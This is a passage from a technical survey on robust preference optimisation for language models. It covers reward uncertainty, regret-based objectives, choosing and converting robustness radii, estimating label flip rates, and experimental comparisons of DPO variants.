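Other methods combine the scores of several reward models into one. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common rules from an adversary who may change the distribution of a response's reward at a cost of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The worst-case reward is

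−β·log E[exp(−r/β)].

This approaches the average score for large β and the lowest score for small β. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the formula gives 0.94 for A and −0.23 for C. The estimate of σ² is poor in practice, with a relative error of about 71% for five reward models.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to DPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They train several policies on separate parts of the dataset and favour responses that all the policies give a reasonable probability. They object that earlier methods, including that of Liu and colleagues, need a baseline policy that the data cover well, and that developers may not have one when the responses come from someone else's model.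 This objection is weaker for the SFT term, which only needs examples of the preferred responses.

### A separate radius for each response

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response y its own radius κ(y). The adversary lowers each response's reward by its full radius, so the robust policy is the ordinary policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ(y)/β) and renormalised. A developer can apply this reweighting to a finished DPO model without retraining it.

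The radii come from a graph that links each pair of compared responses, with each link weighted by the number of comparisons. A response with few or only indirect links to the others gets a large radius. In the three-response example, C's radius is 1.9 times A's. This contrast is smaller than the one between the standard errors because the method measures rewards relative to the average of all three responses, which C's uncertainty also affects.

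The formula has no effect when a prompt has only two responses, which is the most common kind of preference data. The graph gives both responses the same radius, however many times annotators compared them, so the penalty cancels in the normalisation. The theorem behind the radii also doesn't cover new responses that nobody has compared, because they aren't connected to the graph, and these are the responses that matter most for over-optimisation.

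In a simulated grid with risky and safe moves, the robust policy earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke constraints 73% less often. In a test on a language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the radii with a score based on the margin between the two labelled responses. Preference accuracy stayed at 0.58, and the average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to as much as 23.05. They present the wider gap as an improvement, but a pessimistic method should normally make a model less decisive. The language-model test therefore does not support the radii.

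### Regret instead of value

Wang and colleagues argue that worst-case reward is the wrong target. They let the adversary change the rewards of all responses to a prompt by a total of at most δ, the budget. If the aim is the highest worst-case value, the adversary takes the whole budget from the policy's most likely response. The worst-case value is then

E_π(r) − δ·max over i of π_i,

where π_i is the probability of response i. The policy can limit the damage only by spreading its probability, even over responses that the reward model rates as poor.

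Regret is the difference between what the best policy would have earned, had its designer known the true rewards, and what the chosen policy earned. To maximise regret, the adversary adds the budget to a single promising response that the policy rarely gives. The worst-case regret is

max over i of [r_i + δ(1 − π_i)] − E_π(r).

Neglecting a poor response is safe under this measure unless the budget is large enough to make that response competitive. The three-response example, here without a KL penalty, shows the difference.

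| Budget δ | Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Worst-case value | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | Worst-case regret | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 2.5 | Worst-case value | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2.5 | Worst-case regret | 45% | 5% | 49% |

At the larger budget, the value objective gives B a third of the probability, even though B lost most of its comparisons. The regret objective gives it 5%. But C still comes out ahead of A, because the budget doesn't depend on how many comparisons support each reward. The regret objective reduces excess caution, but it doesn't focus the remaining caution on the least certain rewards.

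Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy if the reward model ranks all responses correctly. This result is narrow because both policies hedge, which is unnecessary when the ranking is correct. Always giving the top-ranked response would then be better than following either policy.

For language models, they add a bonus to the learned reward within GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses per prompt and compares each with the group's average. The bonus is largest for responses with a high learned reward and a low current probability. Its budget grows as the policy drifts from the reference:

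δ = δ₀ + α·KL(π‖π_ref).

The justification is a bound on the reward model's average error over the policy's responses. One term of the bound covers errors on the reference model's responses and stays fixed during training, while the other grows in proportion to the divergence. The fixed term is unknown, so the theory doesn't give values for δ₀ and α. In the reported runs with a changing budget, δ₀ was zero, α was 10, and the divergence was averaged over the last 20 updates.

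### Measured effect on over-optimisation

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on dialogue prompts for 300 updates, with five random seeds per method. The training reward came from a small reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, measured as improvement over the starting model. It also gives the learned reward and divergence at that point.

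| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at peak | KL divergence at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, smoothed bonus and changing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, bonus for one response per group | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Five reward models, average minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Five reward models, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
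| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The best regret method reached a peak 13% higher than non-robust GRPO, while the value method did worse than GRPO. This supports the argument about excess caution. However, the regret version closest to the exact formula, which gives the whole bonus to one response, also did worse than GRPO. The gain therefore depends on the smoothing and the changing budget as well as the choice of regret.

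The comparison also favours the new method in some ways. Wang and colleagues searched a grid of budgets and smoothing settings for it, and describe tuning such settings with the stronger reward model's scores, but they fixed the variance penalty's weight at 1. None of the methods used a KL penalty on the policy, which is the most common defence against over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues also note that every method can deteriorate once the policy has drifted too far, so a developer would still need to know when to stop training.

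The benefit varied with the quality of the reward model. When agreement with the gold model was 95.2%, all the methods performed similarly. At 73.6%, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more.

### Whether pessimism can repair an over-confident reward model

Most of these methods can't correct an overconfident reward model, because they estimate uncertainty from that model or from others trained the same way. Hahami and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward model gives a single number with no estimate of uncertainty, and that training on yes-or-no labels worsens its calibration.

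Suppose five reward models all train on the same wrong label and each reaches a margin of 6. The variance between them is close to zero, so the penalty is too. Training them on separate parts of the data helps with isolated errors, since only one model trains on each wrong label, but a bias throughout the dataset will still affect all five.

Distillation trains the policy to match the inflated margins, so the policy inherits the problem. The regret method depends only on the size of the rewards relative to the budget, so if a reward model triples every margin, a fixed budget gives a third of the protection.

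Pessimistic DPO is a partial exception because it refits the implicit rewards while training the policy. Reducing a margin from 6 to 3 raises the nominal loss by less than 0.05, so even a mild penalty can make that reduction. The SFT version also refits the rewards, but it uses the preferred responses as its baseline, which pushes the policy further towards the labelled answer. For a separate reward model, penalising large margins during fitting is a more direct remedy. Like the flip penalty, pessimistic DPO would still favour the worse response after a wrong label, but with less confidence.

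## How the radius is chosen

Each of these methods has a radius, a number that sets the adversary's strength. Papers tend to call it ρ even when it measures different things, so developers have to convert a value that worked for one method before using it as a guide for another. They can choose the radius using sampling theory, an estimate of how many labels are wrong, or trials with held-out data. The radius can also vary from pair to pair.

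### Converting between radii

A chi-squared radius can be much smaller than the shift in the label it allows. DPO-PRO's adversary can shift a soft label q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ is the radius. At q = 0.5, this is √ρ/2, so radii of 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1 allow shifts of up to 0.045, 0.087 and 0.158. Matching a flip radius of 0.1 requires a chi-squared radius of 0.04 at q = 0.5 and 0.11 at q = 0.9.

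Chi-squared divergence is defined either with or without a factor of one half. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) includes the factor, so a radius of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.224 from an even split, rather than the 0.158 allowed without it.

Total variation is easier to interpret, though its meaning depends on what is being perturbed. For a single label, a radius of 0.1 allows a flip probability of 0.1. For a dataset, the radius is the share of the total weight that the adversary may move between examples. If mathematics prompts rise from 5% to 30% of the total weight, the total variation is 0.25, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.32 and the chi-squared divergence, without the factor of one half, is 1.32.

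| Method | What the number limits | Effect of setting it to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip penalty | Probability that one label flips | Up to 0.1 on every label |
| DPO-PRO | Chi-squared divergence of one soft label | Shift of 0.158 at q = 0.5, 0.095 at q = 0.9, none at q = 1 |
| Robust loss for ranked lists | Probability moved away from the observed ranking | The model's order, reversed, gets a probability of 0.1 |
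| Reweighting by total variation | Weight moved between pairs | In a batch of 16, one pair gains the weight of 1.6 others |
| KLDPO | Temperature τ, not a radius | One extra unit of loss multiplies a pair's weight by 22,000 |
| WDPO code | Multiplier on the squared gradient | No fixed limit on movement |
| Regret method | Total change in the rewards for one prompt | 0.1 units of reward |

In KLDPO, a fixed temperature τ gives a radius that changes during training, because the radius also depends on the losses. In the earlier batch of four pairs with one mislabelled, τ = 1 gives the adversary a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.45. If the four losses were equal, the same temperature would give a radius of zero.

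### How β changes the penalty

In DPO, the margin m equals βh, where h is the change in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The flip penalty on a positive margin is therefore ρβh. The target margin, log((1 − ρ)/ρ), depends only on the radius ρ, but the change in log-odds needed to reach it, h = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) / β, also depends on β.

| β | ρ | ρβ | Target margin | Target change in log-odds, h |
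|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.20 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.89 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.031 | 0.80 | 8.0 |

The first three rows have the same penalty per unit of h but very different targets, because β also scales the nominal loss. The last two rows let the policy move about equally far from the reference, although one radius is about fifteen times the other. The implicit reward model becomes more confident in one of these two cases, giving the label a probability of 0.98 compared with 0.69 in the other. Reporting only ρβ or only ρ therefore doesn't fully specify the setting, and anyone who changes β needs to choose ρ again.

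### Radii from sampling theory

Statisticians usually want the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%, a property called coverage. A larger sample resembles the true distribution more closely, so the radius can shrink as the number of examples, n, grows.

Duchi and Namkoong worked out what such a radius does to the loss. If the loss is bounded and the radius is ρ/n in their convention, the worst-case loss is approximately

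average loss + √(2ρ × variance of the loss / n).

The second term is a multiple of the standard error of the average loss, so robust training minimises roughly the upper end of a confidence interval. The robust problem is convex whenever the loss is, whereas adding the variance term directly generally makes the problem non-convex, as *Robust Sampling in Deep Learning* (2020) points out. With 10,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.6, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is 0.0099 above the average loss. The matching radius, without the factor of one half, is 0.00027.

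Kuhn and colleagues use that second convention to show that, at radius r, the worst-case loss is at most the average plus √r standard deviations. They add that most smooth divergences behave like chi-squared when the radius is small. The same formula gives DPO-PRO's penalty. The loss on a soft-labelled pair takes two values that differ by |m|, so its standard deviation is |m|·√(q(1 − q)), and multiplying this by √ρ gives exactly the penalty. With k votes on the pair, a radius of 1/k allows for one standard error, but covering the true q about 95% of the time requires a radius of about 3.84/k. For a panel of ten, that is 0.38, which is larger than any radius Kim and colleagues tested.

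Covering the whole distribution of prompts and responses is much harder. According to *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (2022), the radius typically has to depend on the dimension of the data. In *DRO-REBEL*, Sahu and Wells (2025) collect the rates for robust versions of REBEL, a method that trains a policy by regression on differences in reward. For Wasserstein distance and data of intrinsic dimension m, the covering radius generally shrinks as n^(−1/m). They cite estimates of 30 to 150 for the dimension of features inside language and image models. At a dimension of 30, halving the radius would take about a billion times as much data. Sahu and Wells conclude that low intrinsic dimension justifies a radius of about 1/n, but their own rates contradict this.

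Coverage also has a price in accuracy. For Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergence, the argument in *DRO-REBEL* has three steps:

1. A small radius can raise the average loss by an amount proportional to its square root.
2. A change of that size in the loss can move the best parameters by a distance proportional to the square root of the change, and so to the fourth root of the radius.
3. Coverage needs a radius of order 1/n, so this distance shrinks only as n^(−1/4), while ordinary sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2).

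A radius of order 1/n² restores the faster rate, but the ambiguity set then soon excludes the true distribution and the adversary has almost no effect. Sahu and Wells cite a 2023 paper by Blanchet and Shapiro for the general limit.

Their simulation, in which the adversary changes the proportions of several groups, followed this pattern. Radii calibrated for 50%, 90% and 95% coverage achieved those levels at every sample size, and the error in the parameters fell at roughly the slower rate. With a radius of order 1/n², the error fell faster but coverage collapsed. At 16,000 examples, the 90% and 95% radii were near the point beyond which more coverage meant a much larger error. With four groups, the 95% radius at that sample size would be about 0.0005.

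Another version of the paper proves the faster rate without a shrinking radius, under extra conditions. However, it measures error from the solution that robust training would reach with unlimited data. That solution may be some way from the true parameters, so a large radius can still leave the estimate inaccurate.

The theory is also a poor guide to the numbers in the code. Their chi-squared algorithm searches for a threshold η that minimises

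η + √(2ρ × average of max(ℓ − η, 0)²),

where ℓ is the loss of one example. The standard formula has 1 + 2ρ in place of 2ρ. Without the 1, the expression falls without limit as η decreases whenever ρ is below one half. The answer then depends on how far down the code searches, and ρ is no longer a chi-squared radius.

β enters the bounds as well. For robust DPO, they grow with 1/γ, where γ = β²·exp(4βB) / (1 + exp(4βB))² and B is the greatest length of the parameter vector. With B = 1, 1/γ is about 420 at β = 0.1, 57 at β = 1 and 18,000 at β = 3.

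### Why label error does not shrink with the sample

All these radii protect against having too few examples, but not against errors in the labels. If 80% of people prefer one response in a pair and one label in ten flips at random, the observed share approaches 74% as the developer collects more labels. With a million labels on that pair, a radius calibrated for 95% coverage would allow a shift of less than 0.1 percentage points, while the actual error is 6 points. The ambiguity set would therefore exclude the true value of 80%.

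Kim and colleagues have their adversary perturb the labels for the same reason. A radius for label error should therefore have a floor that stays constant as the dataset grows. Even the part due to sampling often fails to shrink in practice, because developers usually add new pairs with one label each, so the number of labels per pair, k, stays at 1.

### Estimating the flip rate

An obvious lower bound for the radius is the share of labels that are wrong. With a flip penalty of that radius, the model's confidence in a single label does not rise above the labels' average reliability. However, the share of wrong labels is hard to measure.

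The cheapest way to estimate the flip rate is to ask annotators the same question twice. If slips are independent and the two answers agree with probability a, the flip rate is (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2. The retest described earlier gave a rate of 0.2 overall. The same formula gives 0.15 for choices that participants had first called "much better" and 0.29 for those first called "slightly better", so a radius based on the overall rate would suit neither group. Repeating questions also misses errors that people make consistently, as it does with AI judges.

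Careful relabelling by different people can catch such errors. If they reverse 30 labels in a random sample of 300, the estimated flip rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. This estimate is biased upwards if the careful labels also contain mistakes. For example, if the true flip rate is 10% and 5% of the careful labels are independently wrong, the two sets would disagree on 14% of pairs.

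Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each pair without any new labels. Their method, FA-DPO, uses a logistic regression on the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, the regression takes the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them. The loss is the likelihood of the noisy label from the discussion of noise correction, with a separate ε for each pair. Training first warms up the flip model, using what the policy has learned before it begins to memorise errors, and then alternates between updating the flip model and the policy.

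The two theorems behind FA-DPO each assume that either the flip probabilities or the true preferences are already known. One shows that the loss recovers the clean solution if the flip probabilities are right. The other shows that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts the true preferences. The labels alone can't separate preferences from flips. If 74% of a pair's labels favour one response, the true preference could be 80% with a flip rate of 0.1, 100% with a flip rate of 0.26, or 74% with no flips. Only the assumed link between the features and the flip rate distinguishes these cases.

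The features also stay the same if the two responses swap places. The model can therefore learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ, but it can't learn the more familiar bias, which is that the errors favour the longer response.

Even an accurate estimate of the flip rate is not necessarily the best radius. An adversary that shifts every label as far as it can does more damage than random flips at the same rate, and the difference is large for ranked lists.

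### Sweeps over ranked lists

The most common way to choose a radius is to try several. Wu and colleagues, who say their radius must be tuned, published full sweeps for their robust loss on ranked lists. They used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, and corrupted a share of the training rankings by either swapping the two adjacent responses with the closest scores (near-tie corruption) or moving a lower response to first place (top-rank corruption). They then measured Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, on clean held-out rankings.

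| Radius ρ | Clean labels, Qwen3 0.6B | 40% near-tie corruption, Qwen3 0.6B | 40% top-rank corruption, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.268 | 0.203 |
| 0.05 | 0.282 | 0.274 | 0.226 |
| 0.10 | 0.261 | 0.264 | 0.206 |
| 0.15 | 0.269 | 0.256 | 0.219 |
| 0.20 | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.184 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.139 |
| 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 1.00 | −0.054 | −0.053 | −0.034 |

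With 40% of the rankings corrupted, the best radius was 0.05. Setting ρ to 0.4, the share of corrupted rankings, would have ruined the model. Counting reversed pairs explains most of the difference between the two values. A list of four responses contains six pairs, and a near-tie swap reverses one of them, so 40% corruption reverses about 7% of all pairs. The adversary's ranking reverses all six, so by this count a radius of 0.07 would do as much damage. Top-rank corruption reverses one to three pairs per corrupted list, or about 13% of all pairs if each lower response is equally likely to move up.

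The differences near the top of each column are too small to trust. The same setting, ρ = 0.10 on clean labels, scored 0.261 in the sweep and 0.284 in the paper's main comparison, a difference of 0.023, which is as large as the biggest gain from the penalty in the table. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 300 prompts in these sweeps, which would put the standard error of each entry at roughly 0.03. Comparisons between models on the same prompts are somewhat more precise.

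The best radius for this loss seems to be small, and the useful range narrow. In their main results, Wu and colleagues report 14 comparisons with corrupted labels across four models. A radius of 0.05 beat a radius of zero in all 14, whereas 0.10 did so in only five. On clean labels, 0.05 was slightly worse than zero for all four models.

The sweeps for two baselines show how a grid search can mislead. For KLDPO, the score under near-tie corruption rose steadily from 0.206 at τ = 0.05 to 0.267 at τ = 1, the largest value tried. Larger temperatures mean a weaker adversary, and ordinary DPO, the limit as τ grows, scored 0.266, so the best setting in effect removed the adversary. For reweighting by total variation, the best of five radii was 0.10, with a score of 0.270. Wu and colleagues then used these settings in every condition. When they corrupted the top rank in every list and trained Qwen3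 8B, the total-variation method scored −0.056 and DPO 0.039, so a radius tuned on mild noise was harmful under severe noise.

The best radius also depends on the measure used to compare them. In online training of Qwen3 8B with four responses per prompt, a radius of 0.05 gave the largest gain in reward and the most wins according to GPT-4, but a radius of 0.10 gave the best agreement with the reward model's rankings.

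### Held-out labels with the same errors

Wu and colleagues always tested on clean rankings. A developer with many clean labels would train on them, so the usual held-out set has the same kinds of errors as the training set. How this affects the choice of radius depends on the kind of error.

If labels are flipped at random at a rate ε, a true ranking accuracy of A is measured as ε + (1 − 2ε)·A. The better model still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin. At ε = 0.2, a gain of one percentage point is measured as 0.6 points, and detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many pairs.

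Held-out loss behaves differently because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the noisy labels. Suppose a model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and gives them all margins of the same size. On clean labels, the margin that minimises the loss is 2.20. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model agrees with only 74% of them, and the best margin falls to 1.05. A sweep on noisy labels would therefore select a larger radius than a sweep on clean ones. But if the dataset is so large that the model no longer overfits, training on the nominal loss already fits the model to the noisy labels, and a sweep on such labels will select a radius near zero whatever the flip rate.

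Systematic errors are worse. Suppose annotators mislabel one pair in ten because the worse response is longer. A model that has learned this bias would match the wrong labels in the held-out data, while a model whose penalty kept it from learning the bias would lose up to ten points of measured accuracy. The developer would then reject the radius that prevented the bias, and more held-out data from the same annotators would not reveal the mistake.

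Even on clean labels, accuracy is also limited because it does not depend on the size of the margins. If two models both rank 90% of pairs correctly, one with margins of 2.2 and the other with margins of 6, their accuracy is the same, but their average losses are 0.33 and 0.60. Over-trust is this difference, so accuracy cannot detect it. Kendall's τ also depends only on order, so the sweeps above show how the penalty affects the learned ranking but not whether it corrects overconfidence.

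### Radii that vary

Jian and Yang allow a separate radius for each group, which is useful if the developer has measured how reliable each group's labels are. Setting a radius for every pair requires a model to predict it. FA-DPO's flip probability could be used for this, with the caveats above.

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a more general method, developed for forecasting problems. It fits the radius as a conditional quantile, a value that the forecast error stays below with a chosen probability given what is known beforehand. For a probability of 90%, one term in the training loss adds 0.9 for each unit by which the error exceeds the radius, and 0.1 for each unit by which the radius exceeds the error. The average of this term is lowest when nine errors in ten fall within the radius. The term is needed because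 the worst-case loss always rises with the radius, so training on that loss alone could push the radius to zero. A separate penalty on the radius stops it from growing too large.

For preference data, the error would be the gap between a pair's soft label and the share of votes in a careful panel. The inputs could include the topic, the difference in length and the judge's confidence. A few hundred relabelled pairs might be enough to estimate the error for a handful of groups, but hardly enough to train a neural network.

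The radius can also change over time, as the regret method's drift-based budget does. There is less reason to vary the radius when the reward model trains on a fixed dataset, because the labels are equally unreliable throughout training.

### A procedure

A developer with one label per pair, a flip penalty and a modest budget for relabelling could proceed as follows.

1. Draw 600 training pairs at random, remove them from training, and have several careful annotators label each one. Choose people from outside the original pool, and don't show them the first label.
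2. Use 300 of these pairs to estimate the flip rate. If the new majority reverses 36 of the original labels, the rate is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 16%. Check whether it differs sharply by topic or by which response is longer.
3. Fix β, if the method is DPO, before trying any radius.
4. Train at radii of 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.24, with at least three random seeds each. If the best value is the largest one, extend the grid.
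5. Score every model by its average loss on the other 300 pairs, using the careful panel's vote shares as soft labels. Report accuracy separately.
6. Take the smallest radius whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest. Before relying on it, train a policy against that reward model and against the unpenalised one, and have the careful annotators compare the results.

For DPO-PRO, the developer would convert the estimate at a typical soft label. A shift of 0.12 at q = 0.75 corresponds to a chi-squared radius of 0.077. For an adversary that reweights data, the developer would start from the expected change in the mix of prompts, since the flip rate is irrelevant. But an adversary free to reweight single pairs will use a total-variation radius of 0.25 to add weight to high-loss pairs instead of to mathematics. The reward models that Mandal and colleagues trained had deteriorated badly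 by a radius of 0.4.

The procedure assumes that the careful panel is closer to the truth than the original annotators and doesn't share their biases. If the two groups only differ in taste, the 12% measures disagreement rather than error, and a penalty is the wrong response. The procedure also assumes that the sampled pairs resemble those the reward model will later score, which becomes less true as a policy trains against the model. Using a single radius assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly. If step 2 finds that most reversals come from one topic, that topic needs its own radius or better labels.

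## When the penalty helps and when it does nothing

A penalty on the reward margin limits how confident a reward model can become, but most experiments measure how often the model ranks two responses correctly. If a model can fit each pair separately, the label penalty never changes which response scores higher. Any gain in ranking accuracy must therefore come from what the pairs have in common, from a model too small to fit them all, or from when training stops. In experiments, the penalty has improved rankings slightly when labels were badly corrupted and has done little when they were mostly correct.

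### Why the penalty never reverses a preference

Suppose the nominal loss on a pair, averaged over its labels, is lowest at a positive margin. The loss is convex, so moving from a negative margin to zero lowers it. The same move also removes any penalty. A zero margin is therefore better than a negative one, so the penalised loss is lowest at a positive or zero margin. This holds for any penalty that is zero at a zero margin and never negative, including the flip penalty and DPO-PRO at every radius.

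Ranked lists work the same way. If the model scores two responses in the opposite order to the observed ranking, swapping their scores lowers the nominal loss but doesn't change the worst-case loss, because the adversary sorts the same set of scores. The best scores therefore never contradict the observed ranking. At ρ = 1 the observed ranking has no weight and the best scores are all equal, which fits the near-zero correlations that Wu and colleagues measured at that radius.

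A model that fitted every pair separately would thus reproduce every wrong label, or at best replace it with a tie. But a test pair has no label in the training data, so its margin depends entirely on parameters the model fitted to other pairs, and the penalty can change which response scores higher.

For example, a reward model might have only two weights, one for quality and one for length. In half of the training pairs, the responses are equally long but differ by one unit of quality, and 75% of labels favour the better one. In the other half, the responses are equally good but differ by 3.5 units of length, and 99% of labels favour the longer one. The model then has to rank a new pair in which one response is one unit better and the other is one unit longer.

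| Training | Quality weight | Length weight | Margin for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal loss | 1.10 | 1.31 | −0.21 |
| Nominal loss, all rewards halved afterwards | 0.55 | 0.66 | −0.11 |
| Nominal loss, stopped after one gradient step of size 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.37 |
| Flip penalty, ρ = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | +0.13 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | +0.24 |

The penalty corrects the ranking because it cuts the length weight by more than half and the quality weight by only a third. It cuts the length weight more because near-unanimous labels had pushed that weight up, and the penalty reduces very large margins the most.

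The penalty can also make a correct ranking wrong. If 60% of labels favour the better response, 75% favour the longer one and the length gap is 3 units, the nominal loss gives the better response a margin of +0.04. At ρ = 0.1, the margin falls to −0.08. Nothing in the penalty identifies the right feature, so whether it improves rankings depends on how the errors in the data are distributed.

### Ranked lists with corrupted labels

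In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues corrupted 40% or all of the UltraFeedback training rankings, using the near-tie and top-rank corruptions from their sweeps. The table gives Kendall's τ on clean held-out rankings. The first three methods train on pairs, and the list loss with no penalty is the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss.

| Model and labels | DPO | Total variation, ρ = 0.10 | KLDPO, τ = 1 | List loss, no penalty | List loss, ρ = 0.05 | List loss, ρ = 0.10 |
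|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
| 0.6B, near-tie 40% | 0.266 | 0.270 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.264 |
| 0.6B, near-tie 100% | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| 0.6B, top-rank 40% | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.263 | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.236 |
| 0.6B, top-rank 100% | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 8B, clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
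| 8B, near-tie 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 8B, near-tie 100% | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 8B, top-rank 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 8B, top-rank 100% | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

On clean labels, the penalty slightly reduced both Qwen3 models' accuracy at either radius. With near-tie errors, ρ = 0.05 gave gains of 0.005 to 0.018, while ρ = 0.10 made three of the four results worse.

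The largest gains came when every ranking had the wrong response in first place. A radius of ρ = 0.05 then raised Kendall's τ from 0.119 to 0.154 for the 0.6B model and from 0.103 to 0.146 for the 8B model. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 56.0% to 57.7% and from 55.2% to 57.3%, respectively. Both models lost these gains at ρ = 0.10, even though every list was corrupted. A third model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, kept most of its gain. Its τ was 0.051 with no penalty, 0.082 at ρ = 0.05 and 0.079 at ρ = 0.10.

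A model can learn the right order even when every ranking it sees is wrong. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and that B, C and D are equally likely to be moved to first place. The three possible corrupted rankings are BACD, CABD and DABC. A comes before B in two of the three, and the better response likewise comes first in two of the three for every other pair, so the labels favour the right order on average. A model that averages over many similar lists can recover that order, whereas one that memorises each list will copy the errors. The penalty weakens the incentive to memorise, so the gain here plausibly comes from what the lists share. Limited capacity looks like a poor explanation, since the 8B model gained at least as much as the 0.6B one.

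Most of the robust list loss's advantage over DPO comes from training on lists instead of pairs. With every top rank corrupted, switching the 0.6B model from pairs to lists raised the score by 0.083, and adding the penalty raised it by another 0.035. If DPO takes the first-placed response as the winner, the best response is never the winner in a pair in this condition, which may be why all three pairwise methods scored close to zero.

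Wu and colleagues reimplemented the reweighting adversaries, so the comparison is also an outside test of those methods. Total variation beat DPO in four of the ten conditions, and KLDPO beat it in five. Neither came close to the large gains Xu and colleagues reported for KLDPO, although the tests measure different things.

Each score appears to come from one training run, and the test set is so small that no single gain is convincing. There is stronger evidence that the penalty helps on corrupted labels, where ρ = 0.05 won all 14 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent because they share test prompts, but 14 wins would still be surprising if the penalty did nothing.

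### When the policy writes the lists

In a second experiment, the policy generated the responses itself, and a fixed reward model, Eurus 7B, ranked them. Wu and colleagues added no noise, so any ranking errors came from Eurus. With two responses per prompt, their loss is exactly the flip penalty on a single label. The table shows how often Eurus preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before preference training, and how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

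| Model and responses per prompt | Eurus, ρ = 0 | Eurus, ρ = 0.02 | Eurus, ρ = 0.05 | GPT-4, ρ = 0 | GPT-4, ρ = 0.02 | GPT-4, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, two | 61.7% | 62.9% | 56.2% | 7.8% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, four | 61.7% | 64.1% | 61.7% | 5.9% | 10.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, two | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, four | 65.6% | 65.2% | 71.9% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 28.9% |

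Before preference training, GPT-4 preferred the two models' responses 5.9% and 24.6% of the time. Training on four responses without the penalty did not raise these rates, although Eurus preferred the new responses about two thirds of the time. With the penalty at its best radius, the win rates rose to 10.5% and 28.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes longer lists a more reliable training signal.

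This is encouraging because GPT-4 took no part in training, but the effect is small. The Eurus percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, in which case the gains over ρ = 0 are 12 prompts for the smaller model and 13 for the larger. The best radius also differed between the models. The smaller model did best at 0.02, where the larger gained almost nothing. With two responses, the smaller model did worse at 0.05 than with no penalty. A developer choosing the radius beforehand should expect less than the best figures in the table.

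### Changed preferences, prompts and topics

In their emotion experiment, Jian and Yang turned on each of TPO's three defences separately, so the label penalty can be compared directly with shifts of the prompt embeddings. The figures are percentages of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Test data | Qwen2.5 0.5B, DPO | Qwen2.5 0.5B, label penalty | Qwen2.5 0.5B, prompt shifts | Llama 3.2 1B, DPO | Llama 3.2 1B, label penalty | Llama 3.2 1B, prompt shifts |
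|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.87 | 85.64 | 85.93 | 88.75 | 89.75 | 89.78 |
| Changed mix of topics | 81.80 | 82.77 | 82.84 | 88.23 | 89.00 | 88.50 |
| Changed prompts | 83.17 | 84.30 | 84.69 | 87.81 | 89.00 | 88.71 |
| Changed preferences | 82.93 | 83.28 | 85.02 | 86.91 | 87.40 | 87.30 |
| Combined | 82.60 | 83.24 | 84.37 | 87.44 | 87.87 | 87.63 |

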